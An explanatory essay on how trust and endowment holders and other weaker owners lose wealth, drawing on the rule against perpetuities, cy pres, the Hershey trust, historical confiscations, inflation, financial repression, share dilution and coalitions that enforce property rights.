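Suppose a man leaves money in trust for his nine-year-old granddaughter, who is to receive the capital at twenty-five. She will gladly enforce most of his terms because they give her money, but at eighteen she may want the capital at once. Since *Saunders v Vautier* in 1841, English courts have let an adult beneficiary in her position end the trust early, as long as nobody else has a claim on the fund. Most American courts follow *Claflin v. Claflin*, a Massachusetts decision of 1889, and would make her wait if the delay was an important part of her grandfather's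 plan.

In America, the trustee can hold her to the will, and he has a financial reason to do so. If he charges 1% a year on a trust worth 1.1 million, he earns 77,000 in fees over seven more years.

Very long trusts depend even more on the trustee. If every descendant has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a family trust has 32 beneficiaries after 150 years and more than 1,000 after 300. Each share of a 10 million fund would then be worth under 10,000, while the trustee would still collect 100,000 a year. Hardly any beneficiary would have much reason to read the accounts.

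A charity usually has no beneficiary who can sue. For example, no particular poor child has a right to a place at a charity school. Courts have therefore mostly left enforcement to the state's attorney general. Klick and Sitkoff point out that the attorney general is typically an elected politician who gains few votes by supervising charities. Almost half the states also let the donor sue, but this does little to protect a gift after the donor has died.

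Manne (1999), in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, proposes that founders hire independent monitors with a contractual right to sue the charity. Competition between monitors would keep them honest. This might work well while the founder is alive and can replace a lazy monitor, but after the founder dies, somebody else has to do so.

Charities seem to change when their donors die. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* compares American foundations' tax returns with the dates of their donors' deaths, and finds that overhead rises by about 12% relative to grants once the last living donor dies. A foundation that used to spend $10 on administration for every $100 it gave away would then spend $11.20. Some of the increase may pay for work that the donor did for free.

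### How long a family trust may last

Courts also block some instructions in wills. Louise Johnston of St Louis ordered her executor to demolish her house, and the executor was willing. Her neighbours sued, and in 1975 a Missouri court stopped the demolition because it would have destroyed nearly $40,000 of value for no apparent reason.

The best-known limit on private trusts is the rule against perpetuities. Under the traditional rule, an interest in property is valid only if it must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. An interest vests when it belongs to a known person and no condition remains to be met. Judges applying the traditional rule ignore probabilities, so a gift fails if it could conceivably vest too late.

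Suppose the girl's grandfather had tried to provide for her descendants as well.

| Gift in the will | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income to the girl for life | Yes | She is already alive |
| Then capital to those of her children who reach 21 | Yes | Any child of hers will reach 21 within 21 years of her death |
| Then capital to those of her children who reach 25 | No | She could have a baby and die soon afterwards, as could everyone else now living, and the baby would turn 25 too late |
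| Then capital to her grandchildren | No | Some could be born more than 21 years after everyone now living has died |

If the girl dies at 89, the valid version of the trust will have lasted 80 years. Her children will then own the money outright and can spend it or give it away, regardless of what their great-grandfather would have wanted. Many states have softened the rule, for example by waiting to see whether a gift actually vests too late, or by allowing a flat 90 years. Charitable trusts are exempt and can last for ever.

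### Trust money moves to states without the rule

Many American states have dropped the rule against perpetuities for private trusts. *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008) reports that only three had done so before 1986, but nearly half had by the time it was written. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, later reported that a majority had dropped the rule after lobbying by lawyers and bankers.

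Most repeals of the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, followed a federal tax reform. In 1986 Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted a fixed amount per donor. Money placed in a trust under that exemption stays free of estate tax for as long as the trust lasts, so a state that allowed perpetual trusts could offer wealthy families a permanent exemption. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found no evidence that repealing the rule before 1986 had attracted trust money, which suggests that most settlors wanted the tax saving rather than control over later generations.

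Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, used banks' reports to federal regulators to estimate that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved by 2003 to states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. Of these states, the ones that taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere gained nothing. According to a summary by the law professor Lindgren, the others gained about $13 billion each on average, and the main destinations included South Dakota, Delaware and Illinois. The full movement was probably larger, because the data leave out trustees that are not federally regulated banks.

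A later paper, *How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?*, calculates that the tax benefits of perpetual trusts are fairly modest, and concludes from tax returns that these trusts are unlikely to make up a significant part of these states' trust business. This may be compatible with the earlier finding. States that repealed the rule against perpetuities often offered secrecy and protection from creditors too, and families may have moved their money for the combination of benefits.

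The states that won the trust business got little tax from it, and the gains went to local trustees and lawyers. At a fee of 1%, $100 billion in trust assets brings in $1 billion a year, which gives living people with good access to legislators a strong interest in long trusts.

### Redirecting an outdated gift

A charitable trust can outlive its purpose. Courts deal with this through the doctrine of cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". The trustees or the attorney general ask a judge to find that the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable. If the donor meant to support charity more generally, the judge then chooses a new purpose close to the old one.

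Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery had ended by the time a Massachusetts court ruled on the bequest in 1867. The court sent the money to an organisation that educated freed slaves, a use Jackson would presumably have approved of.

Judges have been less willing to act when a purpose is merely a poor use of the money. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a rich suburb of San Francisco. After an oil company bought the shares in 1979, the gift was worth more than $250 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a California court refused.

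The Uniform Trust Code of 2000 also allows cy pres when a purpose has become "wasteful". Klick and Sitkoff think this could apply to the Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania, which had $8.8 billion and supported about 1,700 children, or more than $5 million a child. A wider doctrine frees more money from obsolete purposes, but it also gives officials more room to spend a dead person's money on what they prefer.

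### The abandoned sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave his fortune to a boarding school for poor children. The trust that pays for the school owned about 30% of the Hershey Company and, through shares with extra votes, controlled over 75% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in this one company, so a bad decade for chocolate could have seriously harmed the school.

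In 2002 the Hershey trustees decided to sell the company. The deed of trust gave them full power over investments, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan on 25 July, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

Workers expected a buyer to close plants, residents put up yard signs against the sale, and former trustees spoke out against it. Fisher was running for governor, and both he and his opponent opposed the sale. Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court to block any sale until it had ruled on the plan. His main witness, a former head of the company, testified that a buyer would probably start with the old factory in Hershey. The legislature later passed a law, drafted by Fisher's office, that required trustees to weigh the effect on the community.

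The court granted a preliminary injunction in September, the trustees gave up, and the shares fell to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated how much of these price changes came from the news by using an event study, which predicts a share's movement on a given day from that of the wider market and attributes the difference to the event. The announcement raised Hershey's value by over 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimate that blocking the sale cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The trust's loss was around $500,000 for each of the school's 1,700 children, or $67,000 for each resident of Hershey.

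This evidence comes from one company in one summer, and the $2.7 billion is a doubtful measure of the loss to society. If investors expected a buyer to overpay, the buyer's shareholders would have lost much of what Hershey's shareholders gained. If they expected it to sack workers, the workers would have borne part of the cost. The $850 million is a more convincing measure of the loss to the charity, because the trust would have received the higher price whatever the reason for it.

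Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* recounts with disapproval Fisher's argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The argument has some merit, since charities get tax exemptions because they benefit the public, and Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school. But Fisher was the only official with the power to protect the children's fund, and he had a strong reason to side with the town's residents, who voted in Pennsylvania, over the schoolchildren, who were too young to vote.

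### When states took the endowments

Attorneys general and judges at least work within the terms of a gift, but governments have also taken endowments outright, usually after the endowments had lost the people who might have defended them.

English monasteries held around a quarter of the country's landed wealth, by a common estimate, much of it from donors who wanted monks to pray for their souls. Their most powerful protector was the Pope. Parliament cut off legal appeals to Rome in 1533 and made Henry VIII head of the English Church in 1534. In 1536 it closed most of the smaller houses, which had the fewest powerful supporters. That autumn, rebels in a large northern revolt demanded that the houses be restored, and Henry executed the leaders. The bigger houses then surrendered one by one, often in exchange for pensions for the monks, and by 1540 all of the roughly 800 monasteries had closed.

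Henry and his successors sold most of the land, and the buyers then defended it as their own. When his Catholic daughter Mary restored the Pope's authority in 1554, she had to let the buyers keep it. By then Parliament had also taken the chantries, smaller endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead. The donors' wishes were clear, but the Protestants in power considered such prayers superstition.

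The French Church owned perhaps 6% to 10% of the country's land in 1789. That June many parish priests, who were often poor and resented their bishops, joined the commoners' side in the national assembly. In August the assembly abolished tithes, the Church's tax on harvests. The government was close to bankruptcy, and on 2 November the assembly voted by 510 to 346 to put all Church property at the nation's disposal, as a bishop, Talleyrand, had proposed. In return, the state would pay the clergy and help the poor. Napoleon's agreement with the Pope in 1801 let people who had bought Church property keep it.

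In Muslim countries, donors supported mosques, schools and fountains through a waqf, an endowment that religious law treats as permanent. In early nineteenth-century Egypt, endowed farmland probably made up about a fifth of all cultivated land. The governor, Muhammad Ali, exiled the popular religious leader Umar Makram in 1809 and massacred the leading Mamluks, the old military elite, in 1811. Within about three years he took over the endowed farmland, promising that the state would maintain the mosques. In Istanbul in June 1826, Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, soldiers who had often sided with the religious scholars. He put major endowments under a central ministry the same year.

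In these takings, the state needed money and promised to provide some of the services itself, and the endowments' allies had already lost their power or changed sides. We can't tell from these cases how often an isolated endowment survives, because historians write much less about the ones that rulers left alone.

### The tax on rich universities

The American tax law of July 2025 that gave older people an extra deduction also raised taxes on rich university endowments. Since 2017 private universities with at least $500,000 of endowment per student had paid 1.4% of their investment income. The new law keeps that rate for endowments up to $750,000 per student, and charges 4% between $750,000 and $2 million and 8% above that. The House had wanted a top rate of 21%.

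The higher rates apply to financial years that began after 31 December 2025, so a university whose year starts on 1 July has faced them since July 2026. Harvard has estimated the cost at about $300 million a year.

If an endowment earns 7% a year and the tax covers all of it, an 8% rate takes 0.56% of the fund annually. After 50 years the fund would be 23% smaller than without the tax, compared with about 4.5% smaller at the old rate. This is hard to call expropriation, because 8% is between the 21% that ordinary companies pay on their profits and the zero that most charities pay. But it shows how exposed a small group of rich institutions can be. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans with a lot of confidence in higher education fell from 56% in 2015 to 20% in 2024, and in 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. The law also exempts universities with fewer than 3,000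 fee-paying students, which spares wealthy colleges such as Amherst and Williams and leaves the remaining universities with fewer allies.

### How long an endowment can expect to last

If a fund faces the same risk h of seizure every year, it survives n years with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of lasting 200 years is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%.

People who study very long-term giving, the best known of whom is the economist Philip Trammell, have tried to estimate h. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) argues that, in most circumstances, donors who care about the far future should invest most of their money and give it away later. In a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he suggested a yearly rate of half a percent, which covers both seizure and managers abandoning the founder's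 aims.

*The case for investing to give later* (Hoeijmakers 2020) estimates the yearly risk of losing the assets at between about 0.1% and 4%. Of 23 national stock markets that the economists Dimson, Marsh and Staunton followed from 1900 to 2018, two, Russia's and China's, ended in wholesale confiscation, a rate of about 0.07% a year.

| Yearly risk | Where it comes from | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 200 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
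|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Confiscated stock markets | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | Hoeijmakers, lower bound | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | Trammell | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 4% | Hoeijmakers, upper bound | 2% | 0.03% | Practically none |

None of these figures measures how often states seize charitable funds. Trammell called his estimate "very tentative" and based it on a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last. His list probably suffers from survivorship bias, because an endowment that a local lord seized after ten years is much less likely to appear in the records than an Oxford college. Hoeijmakers took the lower bound from an estimate of existential risk and the upper bound from the rate at which American nonprofits close, often for lack of donations. The stock market figure counts only confiscations that hit a whole country's investors. It would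 miss Henry VIII's confiscations, since most lay landowners kept their land and many gained some.

Counting failed endowments does not solve the problem either, because one government can take thousands of them at once. Trammell imagines a waqf of a billion dollars split into a billion waqfs of one dollar each. A single conquest would wipe them all out, and someone counting failures would conclude that a waqf had less than a one in a billion chance of surviving. Counting survivors has the same problem. If a country's endowments would all be confiscated together or not at all, 200 years without a confiscation count as only one observation, and a yearly risk as high as 1.5% would still produce this about 5% of the time.

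A 0.5% annual risk of losing the fund would not by itself defeat the case for waiting to give. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years*, which promotes a fund designed to invest possibly for centuries, mentions multiplying a gift by 750,000. That is roughly what a 7% annual return produces over 200 years. At that level of risk, the fund has a 37% chance of surviving that long, so the expected value is still about 275,000 times the original gift.

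But the risk is likely to rise as a fund grows. At that rate, $1 billion would become $750 trillion, more than all the household wealth in the world today, and governments would surely try to tax or control the fund long before then. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* says that good design can mostly deal with the risks of losing the money or the mission, for example by keeping the fund legally separate from Founders Pledge. Separation should protect the fund if Founders Pledge fails, but it would not stop a legislature from taxing the fund or a court from rewriting its terms.

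In the middle of the twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were to accumulate for 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay for the government of Pennsylvania, so that nobody there would need to pay taxes. In the 1970s Pennsylvania's courts ruled that such long accumulation was unreasonable, and the income has gone to a Unitarian church body instead.

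## Losing wealth without seizure: inflation, financial repression and dilution

A trust fund can last two centuries without anyone seizing it and still end up nearly worthless if its trustees hold bonds while prices rise. The beneficiaries keep all their legal rights, but the wealth goes to the borrowers who issued the bonds. Shareholders can lose wealth in a similar way when their company sells new shares too cheaply.

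### How inflation shrinks a fixed claim

If savings of V earn interest at a rate i while prices rise at a rate π, then after n years they buy what

V × ((1 + i)/(1 + π))ⁿ

buys today. Suppose the girl's trustee puts 100,000 into bonds that pay 2% a year, and prices rise by 6% a year. After 15 years, with all the interest reinvested at 2%, she has about 134,600. That buys only what 56,200 buys today, so she has lost 44%.

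Lenders who expect prices to rise by 6% normally ask for more than 6% interest. Savers therefore lose heavily when inflation is higher than they expected, or when something stops interest rates from rising with it.

### The German inflation

Germany paid for the First World War largely by borrowing from its own citizens, and kept running large deficits afterwards. Prices rose 2.4-fold during the war and another 30-fold between November 1918 and June 1922, according to *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024). Leaving interest aside, 72,000 marks saved before the war could by then buy only what 1,000 marks had bought before it. Most of the damage to old savings thus came before the hyperinflation of 1922–23, and forward exchange rates suggest that investors did not at first expect it.

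Then the currency collapsed. Braun's *Inflation, 1914-1923* records that a kilogram of rye bread in Berlin cost 163 marks in January 1923 and 233 billion in November. By then the state's internal war debt of 154 billion marks was worth about 15 pfennigs at 1913 prices. The losers included pensioners, landlords on fixed rents and anyone with a savings account or war bonds, while farmers paid off old mortgages with worthless marks.

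Owning shares gave only limited protection, and shares as a whole did very badly. Brunnermeier and colleagues studied about 700 German companies and found that shareholders in heavily indebted ones earned roughly 10% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than shareholders in companies with little debt.

For years the courts let debtors repay old loans mark for mark. One case concerned a mortgage of 13,000 marks, held since 1913, on land in German South-West Africa. When it fell due in 1920, the cost of living had risen about tenfold, but the landowner sent only 18,980 marks, including overdue interest. The lender refused to release the mortgage, so the landowner sued and won in two courts.

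On 28 November 1923 Germany's supreme court reversed those rulings in *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), available in translation from the University of Texas School of Law. The judges held that the civil code's requirement that debtors act in good faith took precedence over the currency laws, whose drafters had not imagined such a collapse. They set no general rate, so lower courts were to consider each case, looking mainly at how much the land's value in paper marks had risen, but also at the debtor's means.

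Government ministers had decided against any revaluation two weeks earlier. Artaud (1990), reviewing *Michael L. Hughes, Paying for German Inflation*, explains why they gave way. Creditors had formed associations in 1922, the judges threatened to strike down any law that banned revaluation, and the cardinal of Munich preached on the commandment against stealing. A decree restored 15% of the value of old debts, and a law of 1925 raised this to 25%, with exceptions. A pre-war mortgage of 13,000 marks was then worth 3,250 in the new currency. Holders of government bonds got much less.

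Even this partial remedy moved about 16 billion marks, or 30% of a year's national income, from debtors to creditors. These creditors had unusually good allies in the judges, many of whom were creditors themselves. They could also claim against land, which had kept its value. Savers with war bonds could claim only against the state, which could not have repaid them in full.

Galofré-Vilà (2021) compared more than 500 cities in *Debunking the idea that interwar hyperinflation in Germany led to the rise…* and found no link between how badly hyperinflation had hit them and how they voted. This is evidence against the common view, which Artaud repeats, that ruined savers later turned to the Nazis in the hope of full repayment.

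### Who loses from moderate inflation

Doepke and Schneider (2006), in *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth*, asked what would happen if American inflation ran five percentage points a year above expectations for ten years, starting from household finances in 1989. They included bonds that households held through investment funds and the debts of companies in which households owned shares.

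Their upper estimate assumes that savers never adjust, so every fixed claim loses 39% of its value. The lower estimate assumes that after the first surprise savers foresee the remaining inflation and get a higher interest rate as soon as each bond or deposit matures. The table gives gains and losses as a percentage of each group's average wealth.

| Households | Savers never adjust | Savers adjust quickly |
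|---|---|---|
| Middle class, 35 or under | +45 | +19 |
| Poor, over 75 | −10 | −1 |
| Middle class, over 75 | −15 | −3 |
| Rich, over 75 | −11 | −5 |

Young families gain from inflation because they have fixed-rate mortgages. About 84% of households over 75 lose, by an average of between half a year's and one and a half years' income. The middle-class old do worst if they never adjust to inflation, because they keep so much in deposits. If everyone adjusts, the rich old lose a larger share of their wealth than other old people because their money is in long-term bonds.

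The government gains between 5% and 13% of a year's national income because inflation reduces the real value of its debt. By 2001 foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, held so much American debt that inflation would have cost them between 4.8% and 7.7% of American national income. Pallotti describes the same split between older savers and younger borrowers in later data.

These figures leave out Social Security, which rises with prices. A widow who lives mostly on Social Security is much safer from inflation than one who lives on bonds. But lawmakers or a bankruptcy court can end a pension's cost-of-living increases, as happened in Greece and Detroit.

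### Financial repression

Savers who expect inflation can ask for more interest or move their money. Financial repression stops them from doing either. It consists of rules that hold savers' returns below market rates, usually so that the government can borrow cheaply.

*The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes how financial repression worked in the decades after the Second World War. Governments capped the interest savers could earn. In the United States, Regulation Q banned interest on current accounts and capped it on savings accounts. Governments also made banks and pension funds hold government bonds, or made banks keep large reserves that earned nothing. Capital controls made it hard to escape low returns by investing abroad, and Americans could not own gold bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974.

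Officials could be frank about the purpose. In 1951 the US Treasury offered investors a slightly higher rate if they exchanged tradable bonds for 29-year bonds they could not sell. William McChesney Martin, then a Treasury official, called this "an attempt to lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues".

To measure what governments gained, Reinhart and Sbrancia reconstructed the debts of 12 countries year by year, worked out the average interest rate and subtracted inflation. They then compared the result with the real rate governments might have paid in a free market. They couldn't observe that rate because nearly every country had controls, so they tried 1%, 2% and 3%.

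Suppose a government owes 80% of national income at 2.5% interest while prices rise by 5% a year. The real interest rate is about −2.5%. If the free-market rate would have been 1% above inflation, the government saves 3.5% of its debt, or 2.8% of national income, every year. The negative real rate alone reduces the real value of the debt by 2% of national income a year, which Reinhart and Sbrancia call the liquidation effect.

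Between 1945 and 1980, average yearly savings ranged from about 1% to 5% of national income across the 12 countries. In the United States they were between 1% and 2.1%, adding up to as much as 76% of one year's national income over the whole period. The last column below gives the liquidation effect in an average year with a negative real interest rate.

| Country | Years with a negative real rate | Average real rate | Debt eroded in such a year, % of national income |
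|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | −0.3% | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | −1.7% | 3.3 |
| France | 65% | −6.6% | 6.1 |
| Italy | 56% | −4.6% | 3.2 |
| India | 50% | −0.9% | 1.3 |
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5% | 3.1 |

Argentina treated its lenders far worse than Britain did but gained only about as much, because people stopped lending to it. Capital left the country despite the controls, and by the early 1980s less than half of the public debt was domestic.

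These estimates depend a good deal on the method. Reinhart and Sbrancia's 2011 draft put the liquidation effect for the United States and Britain at 3% to 4% of national income a year, while the later version put it at about 2% to 3.5%. The Society of Professional Economists' *Beware of financial repression* objects that repression is hard to separate from the great inflation of the 1970s.

Reinhart and Sbrancia tried to separate the effects of financial repression and surprise inflation by estimating what inflation people expected. Inflation was far above the estimate in only 15% to 28% of the years with negative real rates, so they concluded that repression mattered more than surprise, except in the 1970s. This test counts only very large surprises, but a looser definition gave a similar answer. All such estimates are guesses about what savers believed 70 years ago.

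US government debt fell from 106% of national income in 1946 to 23% in 1974. Acalin and Ball (2023) calculated that it would have fallen only to 74% without budget surpluses, surprise inflation and the low interest rates that the Federal Reserve maintained until 1951. Economic growth, the usual explanation, contributed much less to the fall than people had thought.

Some savers avoided these losses by owning shares. In *A Study of Debt and Inflation During a Period of Financial Repression*, Sbrancia (2012) found that the extra return on shares over government debt almost doubled in these years. Savers who could not take the risk of owning shares, or whose pension funds had to hold bonds, did not earn this extra return.

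Real interest rates turned negative again after the financial crisis of 2008, and Reinhart and Sbrancia saw signs that financial repression was returning. In 2010, for example, France changed the purpose of a €37 billion pension reserve fund, which then moved much of its money into short-term French government bonds. Low rates alone are weak evidence of repression, because central banks also cut rates to fight recessions.

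### Selling new shares cheaply

Dilution can take wealth from shareholders in much the same way. If a company has N shares worth P each and sells M new ones at a price q, each share is then worth

(N × P + M × q)/(N + M).

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1,000 in total, and a man owns ten of them, worth 100. The board sells 100 new shares to an insider at 1 each. The company is now worth 1,100 and has 200 shares, so each is worth 5.50. The man still owns his ten shares, but they are now worth 55, a loss of 45.

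If the insider had paid the full 10 a share, the man's ten shares would still be worth 100. Growing companies often issue shares at a fair price, which usually reduces existing shareholders' voting power but not the value of their shares.

Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, express the minority's loss as a fraction of their holding:

d × (1 − k) × i/(1 + i).

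Here d is the discount on the new shares, i is the number of new shares for each old one, and k is the fraction of their proportional share of the issue that minority shareholders buy. In the example, d is 0.9, i is 1 and k is 0, which gives a loss of 45%. The law can reduce the loss by setting a minimum price, which limits d, or by giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy, which raises k. It can also require the minority's approval for large issues.

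The right to buy first is called a pre-emption right. If the man uses his, he pays 10 for ten new shares and ends up with 20 shares worth 110, so he loses nothing. But a child's trustee may have no spare cash, or may not read the notice in time. It helps if the trustee can sell the right. Each right lets its holder pay 1 for a share that will be worth 5.50, so it is worth 4.50. Ten of them sell for 45, which is what the man would otherwise lose.

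### Bulgaria before and after 2002

Bulgaria transferred about a thousand state companies to private owners in 1998 and listed them on its stock exchange. Shareholders legally had pre-emption rights, but the notice periods were short, officials often did not enforce the rights, and nobody could trade them. The only minimum price for new shares was their face value. Bernard Black, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes* that investors, often with political connections, realised they could buy control cheaply and then dilute the other shareholders.

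In December 2000, shares in Sofarma, one of the most heavily traded companies on the exchange, cost around 13 lev. The company announced an issue of new shares at 1 lev each that increased the number of shares by 536%. If 13 lev was a fair value, each share was worth about 2.90 lev afterwards, and anyone who bought no new shares lost 78%. Many small shareholders bought new shares, but the controlling owner's stake still rose from 66% to 77%.

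Sofarma's minority shareholders did better than most. Atanasov and colleagues found that in large issues before 2002, minority shareholders on average bought practically none of the new shares. Some may have stayed out deliberately, because buying shares at a discount makes no sense if the controlling owner is likely to force them to sell at an even lower price later.

In 2002 a new law required listed companies to give all shareholders tradable rights whenever they issued shares, and restricted forced buyouts. Minority shareholders then began to buy roughly their full proportion of new shares. The government changed other things that year, including the capital gains tax, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused this. But 79 companies that had left the stock exchange, and so fell outside the law, kept diluting their minority shareholders as before, so the law probably was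 the cause.

Companies where dilution had been most likely also rose substantially in value relative to the others, even though their reported profits fell. The fall in profits suggests that some controlling owners had switched to other kinds of tunneling.

Russia's experience was worse overall, though its main problem was broader than the issuing of new shares. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, who had supported rapid privatisation, concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that it leads to massive self-dealing in countries that lack institutions to control such dealing.

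Dilution can also be gradual and legal. In *Law and Tunneling*, Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello argue that American law limits tunneling fairly well but can fail to prevent excessive pay in shares. If a company gives its managers new shares equal to 2% of the total every year, an outside shareholder's percentage stake falls by about a third in 20 years. He loses wealth only if the managers' work was worth less than the shares they received, which judges rarely want to decide.

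### Owning less of a growing economy

Someone can avoid all these losses and become much richer, yet own a shrinking share of the economy's total wealth. If her wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 10%, after 30 years she is more than four times as rich but has only a quarter of her original share. Her share falls without any expropriation because the faster growth came from companies she did not own.

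Some writers on AI expect this to happen to human owners in general. They compare these owners with Europe's landed aristocrats, who lost most of their relative power within a century or two of the start of the Industrial Revolution, even in countries that had no political revolution. The aristocrats had seemed well placed to own the new factories and railways, which needed a great deal of capital, because they owned most of the capital at the start and often controlled the government too.

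On this account, the first reason was that the best returns moved from farmland to factories, which landowners did not understand. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He could not tell how much a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill's owner kept most of the profit. Many industrialists also started with one small factory and used the profits to expand, without selling a stake to anyone.

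The obvious remedy, owning a bit of everything, is difficult in practice. An ordinary index fund holds large listed companies, so it buys a new company only after the founders and early investors have made their gains, and it never buys one that stays private. Owning shares also gives investors little control over a company's managers, who know far more about the business than they do.

The argument then relies on compounding. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, existing owners keep what they have and receive a fixed fraction of the new wealth, while newcomers get the rest. The table follows the original owners through ten doublings, after which the economy is 1,024 times as large.

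| Fraction of new wealth going to existing owners | Original owners' share of the total | Growth in their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

The original owners would have to capture nearly all the new wealth to keep their position. But even in the last row they are 58 times richer.

The heirs of the aristocracy who are still rich make the comparison somewhat reassuring, but they are a small group of survivors. England and Scotland had only 322 peers between them in 1707, whereas nobles made up as much as 1% of France's population before 1789 and a larger share of Spain's. Most of their descendants do not live on rents today. Clark and Cummins (2015) followed families with rare surnames in England and Wales from 1858 to 2012 and found that about 70% to 75% of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to each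 new generation. At that rate, a family 100 times as rich as the average would lose most of its lead over four generations but still be three or four times as rich as the average.

A stronger objection is that the newcomers might not be independent. Industrialists competed with the landowners because they worked for themselves. If AI systems instead worked faithfully for their owners, the earnings would go to those owners and newcomers would take much less, as if most of the industrialists had been loyal employees of the aristocracy. Even then, some human owners could fall far behind others, because a retired teacher with an index fund would still not own the best new companies.

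Whether a smaller share of total wealth matters depends on what the owner wants to buy. Food and medicine may become cheap enough that she does not notice the difference. But a house on a particular coast goes to the highest bidder, so its price tends to rise with other people's wealth. The price of political influence may rise in the same way.

### Why these losses meet less resistance

In March 2013 the government of Cyprus proposed to take 6.75% of every bank deposit under €100,000. People protested, and parliament rejected the plan within days. There was no similar reaction in Britain in 1975, when the real interest rate on government debt was −11% and its holders lost a larger fraction of their money in a single year.

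The loss in Britain was harder to notice because the number of pounds did not fall. People often think about how much money they have rather than what it buys. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a study of a German bank's clients in the 1920s, which found that those who saw faster local inflation wanted fewer shares, probably for this reason. Inflation also has many causes, so it is hard to say who took the money. A court that asks only whether the debtor paid the promised sum will find that he did. Many voters also gain from inflation, especially those with mortgages.

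German creditors resisted effectively only after their loss was almost total. At 2% interest and 6% inflation, the girl's fund loses just under 4% of its purchasing power a year. Her father can easily overlook this loss in a report that shows the balance rising.

The best protection against inflation is a claim that rises with prices, such as an indexed bond or pension, but it depends on an accurate price index. From 2007, Argentina understated official inflation, which reduced what it owed on indexed bonds. Short-term deposits help if interest rates are free to rise, and foreign assets help if the owner buys them before the government introduces capital controls. For a child or a person with dementia, a trustee or guardian has to make these choices, and one who fears being sued for a loss may prefer a bond that never falls in money terms.

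## Why stronger groups enforce the rights of weaker owners

A trustee fears a lawsuit only because he expects a judge to rule against him and a bailiff to enforce the ruling. The judge and the bailiff also need reasons to act, especially when their employer is the one taking the property. Anyone appointed to supervise them would need a reason too, and no supervisor could physically stop whoever commands the army.

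Such a ruler may still hold back if enough other people would resist. These people form the enforcing coalition, whose willingness to act together makes a property rule effective. It can include soldiers, tax collectors, voters and lenders.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the version here, which uses invented figures, a ruler tries to take 3 from group B. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if groups A and B both resist, in which case the ruler loses 2.

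| Response | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand by | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Only B resists | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Only A resists | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Both resist | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If this happens only once, A does better by not intervening, whatever B does. B expects this and gives up its 3 without a fight.

A has a reason to help B if A could be the target later. Suppose the ruler makes one attempt a year, and joint resistance now would deter all future attempts, but if A stands by, the two groups will never resist together again. Let q be the chance that A is the target in any later year. With future losses discounted at 5% a year, A's expected loss from standing by is 60q, so A should help B if q is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

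The ruler can make this alliance less likely by sharing the proceeds. If A receives 1 of every 3 taken from B, it will help B only if q is above 27.5%. If A is certain it will never be the target, it has no selfish reason to help B.

Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had supported the Crown while it attacked their rivals, the Whigs. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined to replace him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that both parties condemned, which made it harder for a later king to attack one party with the other's support.

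Officials face a similar problem. If one tax collector refuses to seize a house, he loses his job, but if all of them refuse, the ruler cannot seize it. Dragu and Polborn argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013) that well-known laws on human rights can help, because each official can use them to predict which orders the others are likely to refuse.

People find it harder to coordinate against an act when they disagree about whether it is legal. In *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, Ingham (2025) argues that when some citizens protest such an act and others accept it, each side starts to doubt whether the other would resist a real abuse. Ingham is writing about democracy, but a confiscation that looks like a tax or a security measure could divide property owners in the same way.

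### Law as a shared standard

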